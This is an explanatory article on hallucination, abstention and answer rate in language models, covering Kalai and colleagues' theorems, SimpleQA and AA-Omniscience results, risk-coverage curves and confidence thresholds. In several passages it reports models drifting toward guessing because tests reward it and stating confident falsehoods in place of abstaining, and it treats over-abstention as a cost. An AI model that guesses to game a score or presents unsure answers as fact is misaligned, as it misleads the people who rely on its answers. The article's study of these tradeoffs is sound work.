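# Hallucination, abstention and answer rate in language models: the tradeoffs

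## Hallucination, abstention and answer rate

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It may answer a factual question with a plausible, confidently stated falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. It can also decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", which is called an abstention. A model that answers every question will state many falsehoods. Declining whenever it is in doubt would prevent some of them, but would also withhold some correct answers.

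Researchers define "hallucination" in different ways. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own work. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore count hedged guesses, or even refusals, along with confident errors, so readers have to check both what the rate counts and what its denominator is.

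### One question, three outcomes

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. These were all wrong answers, since his birthday is in autumn. The correct date would have counted as a right answer, and "I don't know" as an abstention, which the prompt called for if the model didn't know.

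Accuracy on a test is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, with abstentions counted as not correct. Error rate is the share of all questions that it answers incorrectly. Answer rate, which papers often call coverage, is the share of all questions that it attempts. Accuracy when answering is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly.

The same four researchers, Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, later ran a comparison that shows why all these numbers are necessary. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports how two small OpenAI models did on the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. The researchers ran the test once with the questions alone and once with an added line telling the model to make its best guess. The last two columns below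 are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 43% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 22% |

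On the bare questions GPT-5-mini made about a quarter as many errors as o4-mini. One might conclude that it knew far more. But when both had to guess, the two models scored almost alike, so the gap in errors came nearly all from GPT-5-mini's willingness to abstain. Abstaining had a price, too. Comparing GPT-5-mini's two runs, it removed roughly 56 points of error and gave up roughly 6 points of accuracy, which is about a quarter of the answers it could have got right. Declining questions that the model would have answered correctly is over-abstention. (The runs were separate, so the subtraction is approximate.)

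A model can lower its error rate by knowing more, which turns wrong answers into right ones, or by answering fewer questions, which turns wrong answers into abstentions. The error rate alone does not show which of these happened. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that most of the gains on short factual questions so far have come from models knowing more facts, and rather little from models getting better at recognising what they don't know.

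### Pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, adjusting it to give higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model is good at imitating text in general. It will complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" with a date, because that is how such sentences continue.

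Post-training is all training after pretraining. It turns the base model, which imitates text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers train the model on examples of good replies and on human or automated judgements of its output. This often reduces falsehoods, but not always. For example, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1.

Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods of post-training. The model produces a reply, a scoring procedure assigns it a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. A reasoning model is one trained this way to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning has no target text to imitate, so the model drifts towards whatever earns a high reward, including guessing if guesses are rewarded.

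### Being calibrated is not the same as knowing which answers are wrong

To abstain well, a model needs a signal of how likely it is to be right, and that signal can be good in two different ways. Calibration means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Discrimination means that the signal separates the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong.

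Suppose two models answer the same twenty questions and each gets twelve right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to ten answers, nine of them right, and 30% to the other ten, three of them right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If each withholds answers below 50% confidence, Model A answers every question and makes eight errors, while Model B answers ten questions with one error but withholds three right answers. Raising the threshold above 60% would make Model A withhold everything. Its confidence matches its average accuracy but is useless for choosing which questions to answer. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6.

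### Why error-free training text still produces errors

Some hallucinations come from false statements in the training data. Kalai and his co-authors argue that a model trained on a corpus with no falsehoods would still make things up, because some facts follow no pattern. Spelling follows rules that recur in millions of sentences, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. Any finite corpus omits most people's birthdays but contains plenty of evidence that a sentence about a birthday ends in a date, so a model can learn to give a date without learning the correct one.

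A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors on this definition, and neither does one that recites random passages from its training text. But neither model matches the distribution of the text as a whole, which is the goal of pretraining. The problem concerns models that match it reasonably well.

Kalai and colleagues answer by comparing generation with an easier task: looking at a finished response and judging whether it is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text comes from V only. Then they imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can sit this test. It counts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as invalid otherwise.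 The share of items it sorts wrongly is its misclassification rate. The theorem is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof has two cases. In the first, the model accepts a false text as valid. That text has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, but acceptance means that the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so it appears in the model's output more than twice as often as in the test. In the second, the model rejects some true texts. These make up a certain share of the training distribution, and a model that matches the distribution must put about the same share of its probability on texts that it rates as unlikely. True texts can take up very little of this probability, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest falls on errors.

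The correction terms are usually small. For birthdays in a fixed format there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is well under one per cent even if "I don't know" also counts as valid. The term δ measures calibration in a weak sense, as the gap between the probability that the model puts on its own high-probability texts and the probability that the training distribution puts on them. If δ were large, scaling all those probabilities up or down by one factor would improve the model's next-token predictions, so ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. A model can be calibrated to text in this way without being able to report a sensible confidence in its answers.

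When nothing separates true claims from false ones, the model can only guess at random in the test. Its misclassification rate is then near one half, and the bound puts its error rate near 100%. An error rate this high is expected when a model guesses an unknown birthday, because only one of 365 dates is correct.

The bound also covers errors not caused by missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 replied "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The model processes the word in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and reliably gets the correct answer, 1.

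### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, the theorem has a sharper consequence, which Kalai and Vempala first proved in 2024 for a simpler setting without questions or abstentions. It relies on Alan Turing's statistical idea that when you draw many items at random from a population, the share of draws whose item appeared exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new.

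Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Two hundred are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it, and the other 800 repeat the birthdays of fifty famous people. The once-seen share is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. (This is the share of statements; 80% of the people appear only once.) By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people missing from the corpus, so the model will have no information about their birthdays. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in pretraining data, a pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals are repeated so often that their once-seen share is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

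The full statement again has correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| now stands for the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. The term in N is not always negligible. With a once-seen share of 20%, perfect calibration and a million birthday statements, it takes off nearly 12 points and leaves a guaranteed floor of about 8%. With a billion statements the floor is about 19%. The round "at least 20%" is thus a large-corpus figure.

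The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the answer to a question that never appeared in the training data as if it were chosen at random after training. This is valid because nothing in the training data depends on that answer, and it means no algorithm can do better than chance on such questions. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about the once-seen share, so the lower bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

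That constructed model shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not eliminate hallucination. The model memorises every answer it has seen. For a question it has not seen, it abstains exactly as often as the text abstains on that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. It has learned how often people decline to answer, which has no connection with what the model itself does not know.

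### What the result assumes

The mathematical analysis assumes that every training statement is true, that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data, and that each question has one correct answer, written in one way and chosen at random, independently of the other answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions are unrealistic and expect more realistic conditions to raise error rates. That seems right for false training data and for facts that can be phrased in several ways, but it is less clear when answers follow a pattern.

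On that assumption, a model can never do better than chance on anything it has not seen. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2024 version leaves essentially no room for a model to discover anything, because it treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. They relax the assumption by supposing that the data make some conjectures more plausible than noise without settling them. A model that states these conjectures produces truths and falsehoods in proportion to how many are true, so if half are true, it can expect one hallucination per discovery. The theorem is therefore strongest for birthdays, thesis titles and the dates in obituaries, and weakest where an unseen answer follows from things the model has seen, as in arithmetic.

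Models can also get factual questions wrong when they have learned the answer. People mention published articles and books repeatedly, in places such as personal pages and reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when the prompt resembled the original passage, but failed to recall 25–33% across differently worded questions unless they reasoned first. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) similarly found that in 16–47% of the hallucinations of instruction-tuned models, the model had put substantial probability on the correct answer, and that this share rose with model size. The once-seen result explains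 a minimum hallucination rate for rare facts, but much of the error in current models on well-documented facts comes from failed retrieval.

### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (published in *PNAS* in February 2026), tested whether errors follow the once-seen share. They began with bigram models, which choose each word based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records from IMDb, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They changed how often records repeated to move the once-seen share from 0% to 100%. As it increased, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

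That is only half of what the theorem would predict if miscalibration is ignored. The result is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the once-seen share. The once-seen share of a corpus is therefore not, by itself, a model's minimum error rate. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied a lot between models and datasets, and they treated the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect.

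They then fine-tuned versions of T5 and GPT-2, both transformers, on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when a smaller share of the facts appeared only once in the training data. In another experiment, they held that share fixed and deliberately worsened calibration. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last third of training cut hallucination by about 40% in the smallest T5 model. Accuracy on prompted questions stayed level, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slightly. In GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%.

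The theory predicts the right direction in both settings, including the counterintuitive claim that a less calibrated model can hallucinate less. The remedy looks fragile. The experiments use small, old models and biographies generated from templates, and free generation differs from answering a user's question. The paper also lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the paper tests, so a more independent replication would be useful.

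### Why hallucination is still avoidable

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues (2025) state in their preprint that the result applies only to base models, and they describe a model that never hallucinates. It answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The bound permits this because the model abstains far more often than ordinary text does, which makes it badly calibrated to text and so makes δ large. Post-training can also make a real model less calibrated to text, because its reward need not favour imitating text. OpenAI's published plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. Vempala (2025) said in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the preprint, that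 nothing in principle stops post-training from bringing hallucination down to zero.

Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the calibration requirement from the 2024 framework, in which a model cannot abstain. They show that any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, and that more data alone does not fix this. Unless it can abstain, a model must either repeat what it has seen or risk being wrong.

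The database model never errs, but it is useless for nearly everything people ask. A useful model has to abstain on the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest, which requires discrimination, the ability to tell the two apart. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Its discrimination, measured as the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, is 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To reduce errors to 5% by abstaining, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers, leaving 36 of the original 75 per 100 questions. At a discrimination of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on realistic factual questions, it still loses about 28% of its right answers. The loss drops below 5% only at 0.95 or better, which no method they reviewed had reached on such questions.

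Yona and her co-authors conjecture that models may never separate their correct answers from their errors cleanly enough to avoid this loss. Kalai and his co-authors emphasize incentives, since most tests give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. Both explanations can be right. Better incentives would get a model to use whatever ability it has to tell its correct answers from its errors, but a model with as little of that ability as the one in the simulation would still have to choose between its 25 errors and its 39 lost answers.

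## Measuring errors and unanswered questions together

Weighing errors against unanswered questions requires counting both, so the basic record of a model's performance on a test is how many questions it got right, got wrong and left unanswered. Every published rate is a ratio calculated from these counts, and no single ratio conveys all three.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare two imaginary models. A cautious model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right. A bold model answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Measured over all questions, the cautious model has the lower error rate, 0.05% against 8%, and the bold model has the higher accuracy, 72% against 4.95%. Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain. If the bold model answered only the 5% of questions it was surest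 of, it might also get 99% of them right.

Any single score over all questions also assigns a value to abstention. Accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer, while error rate treats it like a right one. A model can therefore lower its error rate by withholding answers at random. Accuracy minus error rate scores an abstention halfway between a right and a wrong answer. Accuracy on answered questions ignores abstentions, so a model that answers only one easy question out of a thousand can score 100%.

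Calibration error, the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, can't replace a joint measure of errors and unanswered questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, reports it alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong has zero calibration error if it reports 0% confidence in every answer. Reporting 0% confidence would give a model that is always right the worst possible calibration error.

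### How much an error must cost to change the ranking

On the bare SimpleQA questions in the earlier table, o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's. But GPT-5-mini's error rate was 56 points lower, and it was right about twice as often when it answered.

An error penalty combines the counts into one score and makes the price of an error explicit. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then per hundred questions GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L. The scores are equal when 56.0L = 4.6, which makes L about 0.08. So o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who thinks that a wrong answer costs less than about a twelfth of what a right answer is worth. (The same L also determines how sure a model should be before it answers.)

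The penalty L at which GPT-5-mini and o4-mini score equally changes from run to run. In a September 2025 post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues gave 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% unanswered for GPT-5-mini, and 24%, 75% and 1% for o4-mini, all taken from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. With those figures, the scores are equal at L = 2/49, or about 0.04. For the *Nature* paper, they ran both models again with the default settings of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. GPT-5-mini answered 48% of the questions in the system card's figures and 37% in the later run. The answer rate therefore depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model, and needs to be measured again for a different setup. The ranking is more robust, as GPT-5-mini scores higher in both runs at any penalty above a tenth of a point.

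### What the withheld answers were worth

When the prompt included a line asking for a best guess, GPT-5-mini's unanswered share fell by 61.7 points and its right answers rose by 5.8 points. If all the extra right answers came from questions it had declined before, its answers to those questions were right about 9% of the time (5.8/61.7). The answers it gave without the added line were right 43% of the time. GPT-5-mini therefore had a useful signal of which questions it could answer correctly, since it abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

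The estimate assumes that the added line changed only whether the model answered, and that the questions it had already answered got the same results in the second run. This can't be exactly true, because models often give different answers to the same question on different runs. If one point of the original 16.0 turned wrong in the second run, the withheld answers must have supplied 6.8 points of right answers, and they were right 11% of the time. Sampling noise over 4,326 questions could also move the 9% by two or three points in either direction.

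Even at 11%, GPT-5-mini had little to gain by guessing. Guessing added 5.8 points to its accuracy and 55.9 points to its error rate, so it raises the score only if L is below about 0.10.

### Risk-coverage curves

The penalty calculation ranks the two models, each at its own answer rate. It doesn't show which model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because that comparison requires both models to answer the same share of the questions.

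In research on models that may decline to answer, "risk" means the share of attempted questions that the model gets wrong, or 100% minus accuracy when answering. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage (the answer rate). To draw one, a tester makes the model answer every question, gives each answer a confidence score and sorts the answers from most to least confident. The tester then goes down the list and, after each answer, records the share of answers so far that are wrong.

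The two models from the earlier example each get twelve of twenty questions right, so both have a risk of 40% at full coverage. Model B's ten most confident answers contain one error, so its curve passes through 10% risk at 50% coverage. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so withholding its least confident answers is no better than withholding answers at random, and its expected curve is flat at 40%. A model with the same knowledge that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would stay at zero risk up to 60% coverage, then climb to 40%. The right-hand end of the curve shows how much a model knows, and the drop towards the left shows how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

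The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. Zhang and colleagues use this area to compare methods with an adjustable confidence threshold. But the area averages over answer rates that nobody would use in practice. When two curves cross, the model with the smaller area can be worse at the answer rate someone needs.

The SimpleQA runs provide two points for each model. Near full coverage the models are almost level, with risks between 78% and 80%. At 37% coverage GPT-5-mini has a risk of 57%, but there is no figure for o4-mini. If o4-mini withheld answers at random to reach the same coverage, its risk would stay at 79%. If a perfect filter kept all its right answers, its risk would fall to 44%, since 20.6 of the 36.8 answers per hundred questions would be right. GPT-5-mini's 57% lies between the two, so nobody can tell from these counts which model has better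 discrimination. To find out, a tester would have to collect confidence scores for o4-mini's answers and draw its curve.

A model that learned when to abstain during training is harder to compare with other methods because it has a single answer rate and no threshold to adjust. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the competing method's threshold until it answers the same share of questions, then compare the two risks. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, one of their abstention-trained models answered 72.7% of the questions, so they set the competing method to answer 72.7% as well.

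They also split the risk at a fixed coverage c into parts, for a model before and after someone applies an abstention method to it:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the model's risk when it answers everything. G_ans is the number of wrong answers the method turned right, minus the number of right answers it turned wrong, divided by the number of questions still answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the model originally got wrong.

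Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and after training it answers only 70 of them. Among those 70, training turned five wrong answers right and two right answers wrong. The model originally got 24 of the 30 withheld questions wrong. That leaves 40 − 3 − 24 = 13 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 19%. The formula gives the same result, 57% − 4% − 34% = 19%. Without the split, a tester could not tell how much of the improvement came from better answers and how much from better abstentions.

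Without r₀, G_dis can make a model's judgement look better than it is. By the estimate above, about 91% of the answers that GPT-5-mini withheld would have been wrong. But 78% of its answers are wrong when it has to guess, so if it had withheld answers at random, about 78% of those would have been wrong too.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics such as law, health, business and software. The model cannot use search or other tools. The prompt instructs the model to be clear when it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but gives no number for how much better.

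Another language model then sorts each reply into one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which the answer key lists as 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the reply counts as not attempted.

The headline score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, is

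100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

This is an error penalty of L = 1, with scores from −100 to 100. A partly correct answer scores 0, like an abstention. A model that never answered would also score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the paper. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. They add that no model came close to refusing everything, since the lowest answer rate was 42% and the next lowest 65%.

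The hallucination rate that they publish beside the index has an unusual denominator:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right, so it can be very high for a model that knows a great deal. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Of the 43 questions in every hundred that it did not get right, it answered 37 (86%) wrongly, and the other 6 were partly right or unanswered. It was therefore wrong on 37% of all questions and on between 37% and 39% of those it attempted. When it didn't know the answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining.

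The table compares GPT-5.5 with some models from the paper on the original version of the test. The accuracy figures and hallucination rates are published, except the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.1, which is derived from its published index of 4.8. The other columns are calculated. "Right when answering" leaves out partly correct answers, whose number is not published for each model.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right when answering | Index |
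|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 61% | 20 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% | about 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 54% | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% | −6 |

GPT-5.5 has the worst hallucination rate in the table but is also the most likely to be right when it answers. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are right about equally often when they answer, although their hallucination rates are 81% and 26%, respectively. Haiku's rate is lower because it declines most of the questions it can't answer correctly. This is useful if the model can hand declined questions to a search tool, as Jackson and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't make the answers Haiku gives more trustworthy than GPT-5's.

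The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, it has 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 unanswered, and its rate is 20/40, or 50%. The rate rises because the same 20 errors are now divided by a smaller number of questions that the model didn't get right. The index reflects this change better, rising from 30 to 40.

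### The newest scores

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had made public and others that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

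Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, now calls the index the net score. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%) have the lowest hallucination rates.

Out of a hundred questions, Fable 5.1's 68 right answers and net score of 46 imply 22 wrong answers, with the other 10 questions partly right or unanswered. By the page's definition, its hallucination rate is then about 70%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones, with more than a third of the questions partly right or unanswered. Fable 5.1 therefore gets about nine more questions right than Carbon but makes about 17 more errors. The two would tie at an error penalty of about 0.5, so Fable 5.1 is the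 better choice if a wrong answer does a quarter as much harm as a right one does good, and Carbon is better if the harm and good are equal.

Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate is also easy to misread. Its net score is at most 46, the third-place score, so its accuracy is at most about 48%. It makes very few errors, but it also gets at least ten fewer questions right than Carbon.

None of these figures compares models at the same answer rate, because each model contributes one point under one prompt. Fable 5.1 is wrong on about 24% of the questions it attempts and Carbon on about 7%, but Carbon attempts far fewer. Suppose a filter removed Fable 5.1's least confident answers until its answer rate matched Carbon's. If its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well enough, its error rate on the remaining questions could fall below Carbon's. If its confidence were useless,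 that error rate would stay at about 24%. The leaderboard is a guide to how the models behave as shipped, with no filter added.

Artificial Analysis also uses the results in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy on this test has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Under that formula, a model that never answers scores 5 points out of 15, the same as a model that answers every question and gets half of them right.

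### Grading errors and contested answers

All of these counts depend on a grader that can be wrong. Kalai and colleagues graded SimpleQA with GPT-4.1, the standard grader for that test. They also cite evidence that language-model judges make mistakes even in mathematics and sometimes accept long, incorrect answers. Such errors favour models that guess by giving them credit for some of their wrong answers.

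Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader for AA-Omniscience because it agreed with human graders more closely than the other models they tried, including GPT-5. Version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna. Changing the grader seems to have little effect on overall results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the graders in its Intelligence Index to a newer model in August 2026, most models' scores changed by less than a point, the largest rise was 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top. But that index averages many tests, so this is weak evidence about individual grades on AA-Omniscience.

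Near misses and hedged answers are harder to grade, and the paper's instructions to the AA-Omniscience grader are inconsistent about them. If the key is "100 million", the grader should mark "100.2 million" as correct, but if the key is 28 million, it should mark "28.1 million" as only partly correct because it gives more detail than the key. It should accept 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73, yet mark "1.5" as incorrect when the key is "1.5.0". One sample reply says the model doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The answer is Ginet, and the grader should mark the reply as not attempted. Another grader could reasonably count it as right, and a user who took the first name would be misled.

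The boundary between "incorrect" and "partly correct" affects the published numbers most. Moving one reply in a hundred from "incorrect" to "partly correct" raises the index by one point and lowers the hallucination rate by more, because that rate has a smaller denominator. For GPT-5.5 on the original test, the hallucination rate would fall by more than two points, from 37/43 to 36/43.

Mistakes in the answer key can lower a model's net score more than its accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of the questions and a model answers those questions correctly. Its accuracy falls by 2 points, but its net score falls by 4, since each of those questions counts −1 instead of +1. A model that abstains on them loses no points. As models improve, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their apparent errors. The effect is negligible for o4-mini, which got 77% of SimpleQA wrong, but for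 a model like Gemini 4 Carbon, with about five errors per hundred questions, two wrong keys per hundred could account for a large part of the apparent error rate.

The questions in AA-Omniscience are particularly exposed to this because Artificial Analysis used a system built on GPT-5 to generate them from authoritative sources. The system also revised or removed unclear questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Version 1.1 corrected some faulty questions that had still got through. Jackson and colleagues also warn that questions worded by GPT-5 could favour models from the same family.

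Someone comparing two models can limit these problems by checking a sample of the graded replies by hand, especially those where the models received different grades. The check should cover abstentions as well as errors, since a grader may count a hedged guess as either. Longer replies take more work to check because one reply can contain many claims, some right and some wrong, as in the HalluHard benchmark.

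## Deciding how sure a model must be before it answers

The error penalty L, used in the previous section to rank finished models, also gives a rule for a single question. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when this is positive, which happens when

p > L/(1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the confidence threshold for answering is L/(1 + L). It is 0.5 for L = 1, 0.75 for L = 3 and 0.9 for L = 9. When there is no penalty for a wrong answer, as on most tests, the threshold is 0 and a model should attempt every question, however unsure it is. The penalty that corresponds to a chosen threshold t is L = t/(1 − t).

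The rule comes from C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read characters. Chow (1957) attached weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, where a rejection meant that the machine declined to identify a character. In 1970 he set out the best rule for rejecting and the resulting tradeoff between errors and rejections. Later papers often state the rule in terms of penalties. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a penalty of 0 for a right answer, 1 for an error and c for a rejection, so the best policy is to reject when the most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. Setting c = 1/(1 + L) gives the threshold above. The penalty c can vary by question, which matters for a chatbot that gets both crossword clues and questions about drug doses.

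GPT-5-mini's withheld answers were right about 9% of the time, so the rule gives the same break-even penalty as before, about 0.10. But 9% is an average, and up to a fifth of the questions it declined could have had better than even odds of a correct answer. At L = 1, the model should have answered those.

### An example with 1,000 questions

A hypothetical model is given 1,000 questions, and its confidence in each answer exactly matches its chance of being right. That chance is 95% on 300 of the questions, 80% on 200, 60% on another 200 and 20% on the last 300. The table shows the results at four confidence thresholds, with the total score under three penalties.

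| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy when answering | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answers all) | 625 | 375 | 0 | 62.5% | 250 | −500 | −2,750 |
| 0.5 | 565 | 135 | 300 | 81% | **430** | 160 | −650 |
| 0.75 | 445 | 55 | 500 | 89% | 390 | **280** | −50 |
| 0.9 | 285 | 15 | 700 | 95% | 270 | 240 | **150** |

Under each penalty, the best score (in bold) is at the threshold that the formula gives. Picking the wrong threshold can lower the score a lot. A model that answers everything gets the most questions right, but with L = 3 it scores 500 points less than one that never answers.

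As a model declines more groups of questions, starting with those it is least likely to get right, it gives up more right answers for each error it avoids. Declining the 20% group removes 240 errors and gives up 60 right answers, or 0.25 per error. Declining the 60% group as well removes 80 more errors and gives up 120 more right answers, or 1.5 per error. The ratio is 4 for the 80% group and 19 for the 95% group. For a group with probability p of being answered correctly, the ratio is p/(1 − p), and the rule is to decline the group if this is below L. L is therefore the largest number of right answers that someone would give up to avoid one wrong answer.

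The threshold is easy to confuse with accuracy when answering. A threshold of 0.75 is the minimum certainty for an answer, and most of the model's answers are more certain than that, so 89% of its answers are right. Someone who sets the threshold at 0.9 to get about nine in ten answers right ends up with 95% right, but the model gives 160 fewer right answers and only 40 fewer errors than at 0.75.

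The example also suggests that L need not be exact. Any penalty between 1.5 and 4 leads to the same decisions, because no question in the example has a probability between 60% and 80%. Real confidence scores are less neatly separated, but choosing L = 3 instead of L = 2 changes the decision only for questions with a 67% to 75% probability of a right answer.

### When the model's confidence is wrong

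Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are known, but in practice they are estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best tradeoff when the estimates contain errors. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), the rule performs poorly when those errors are large.

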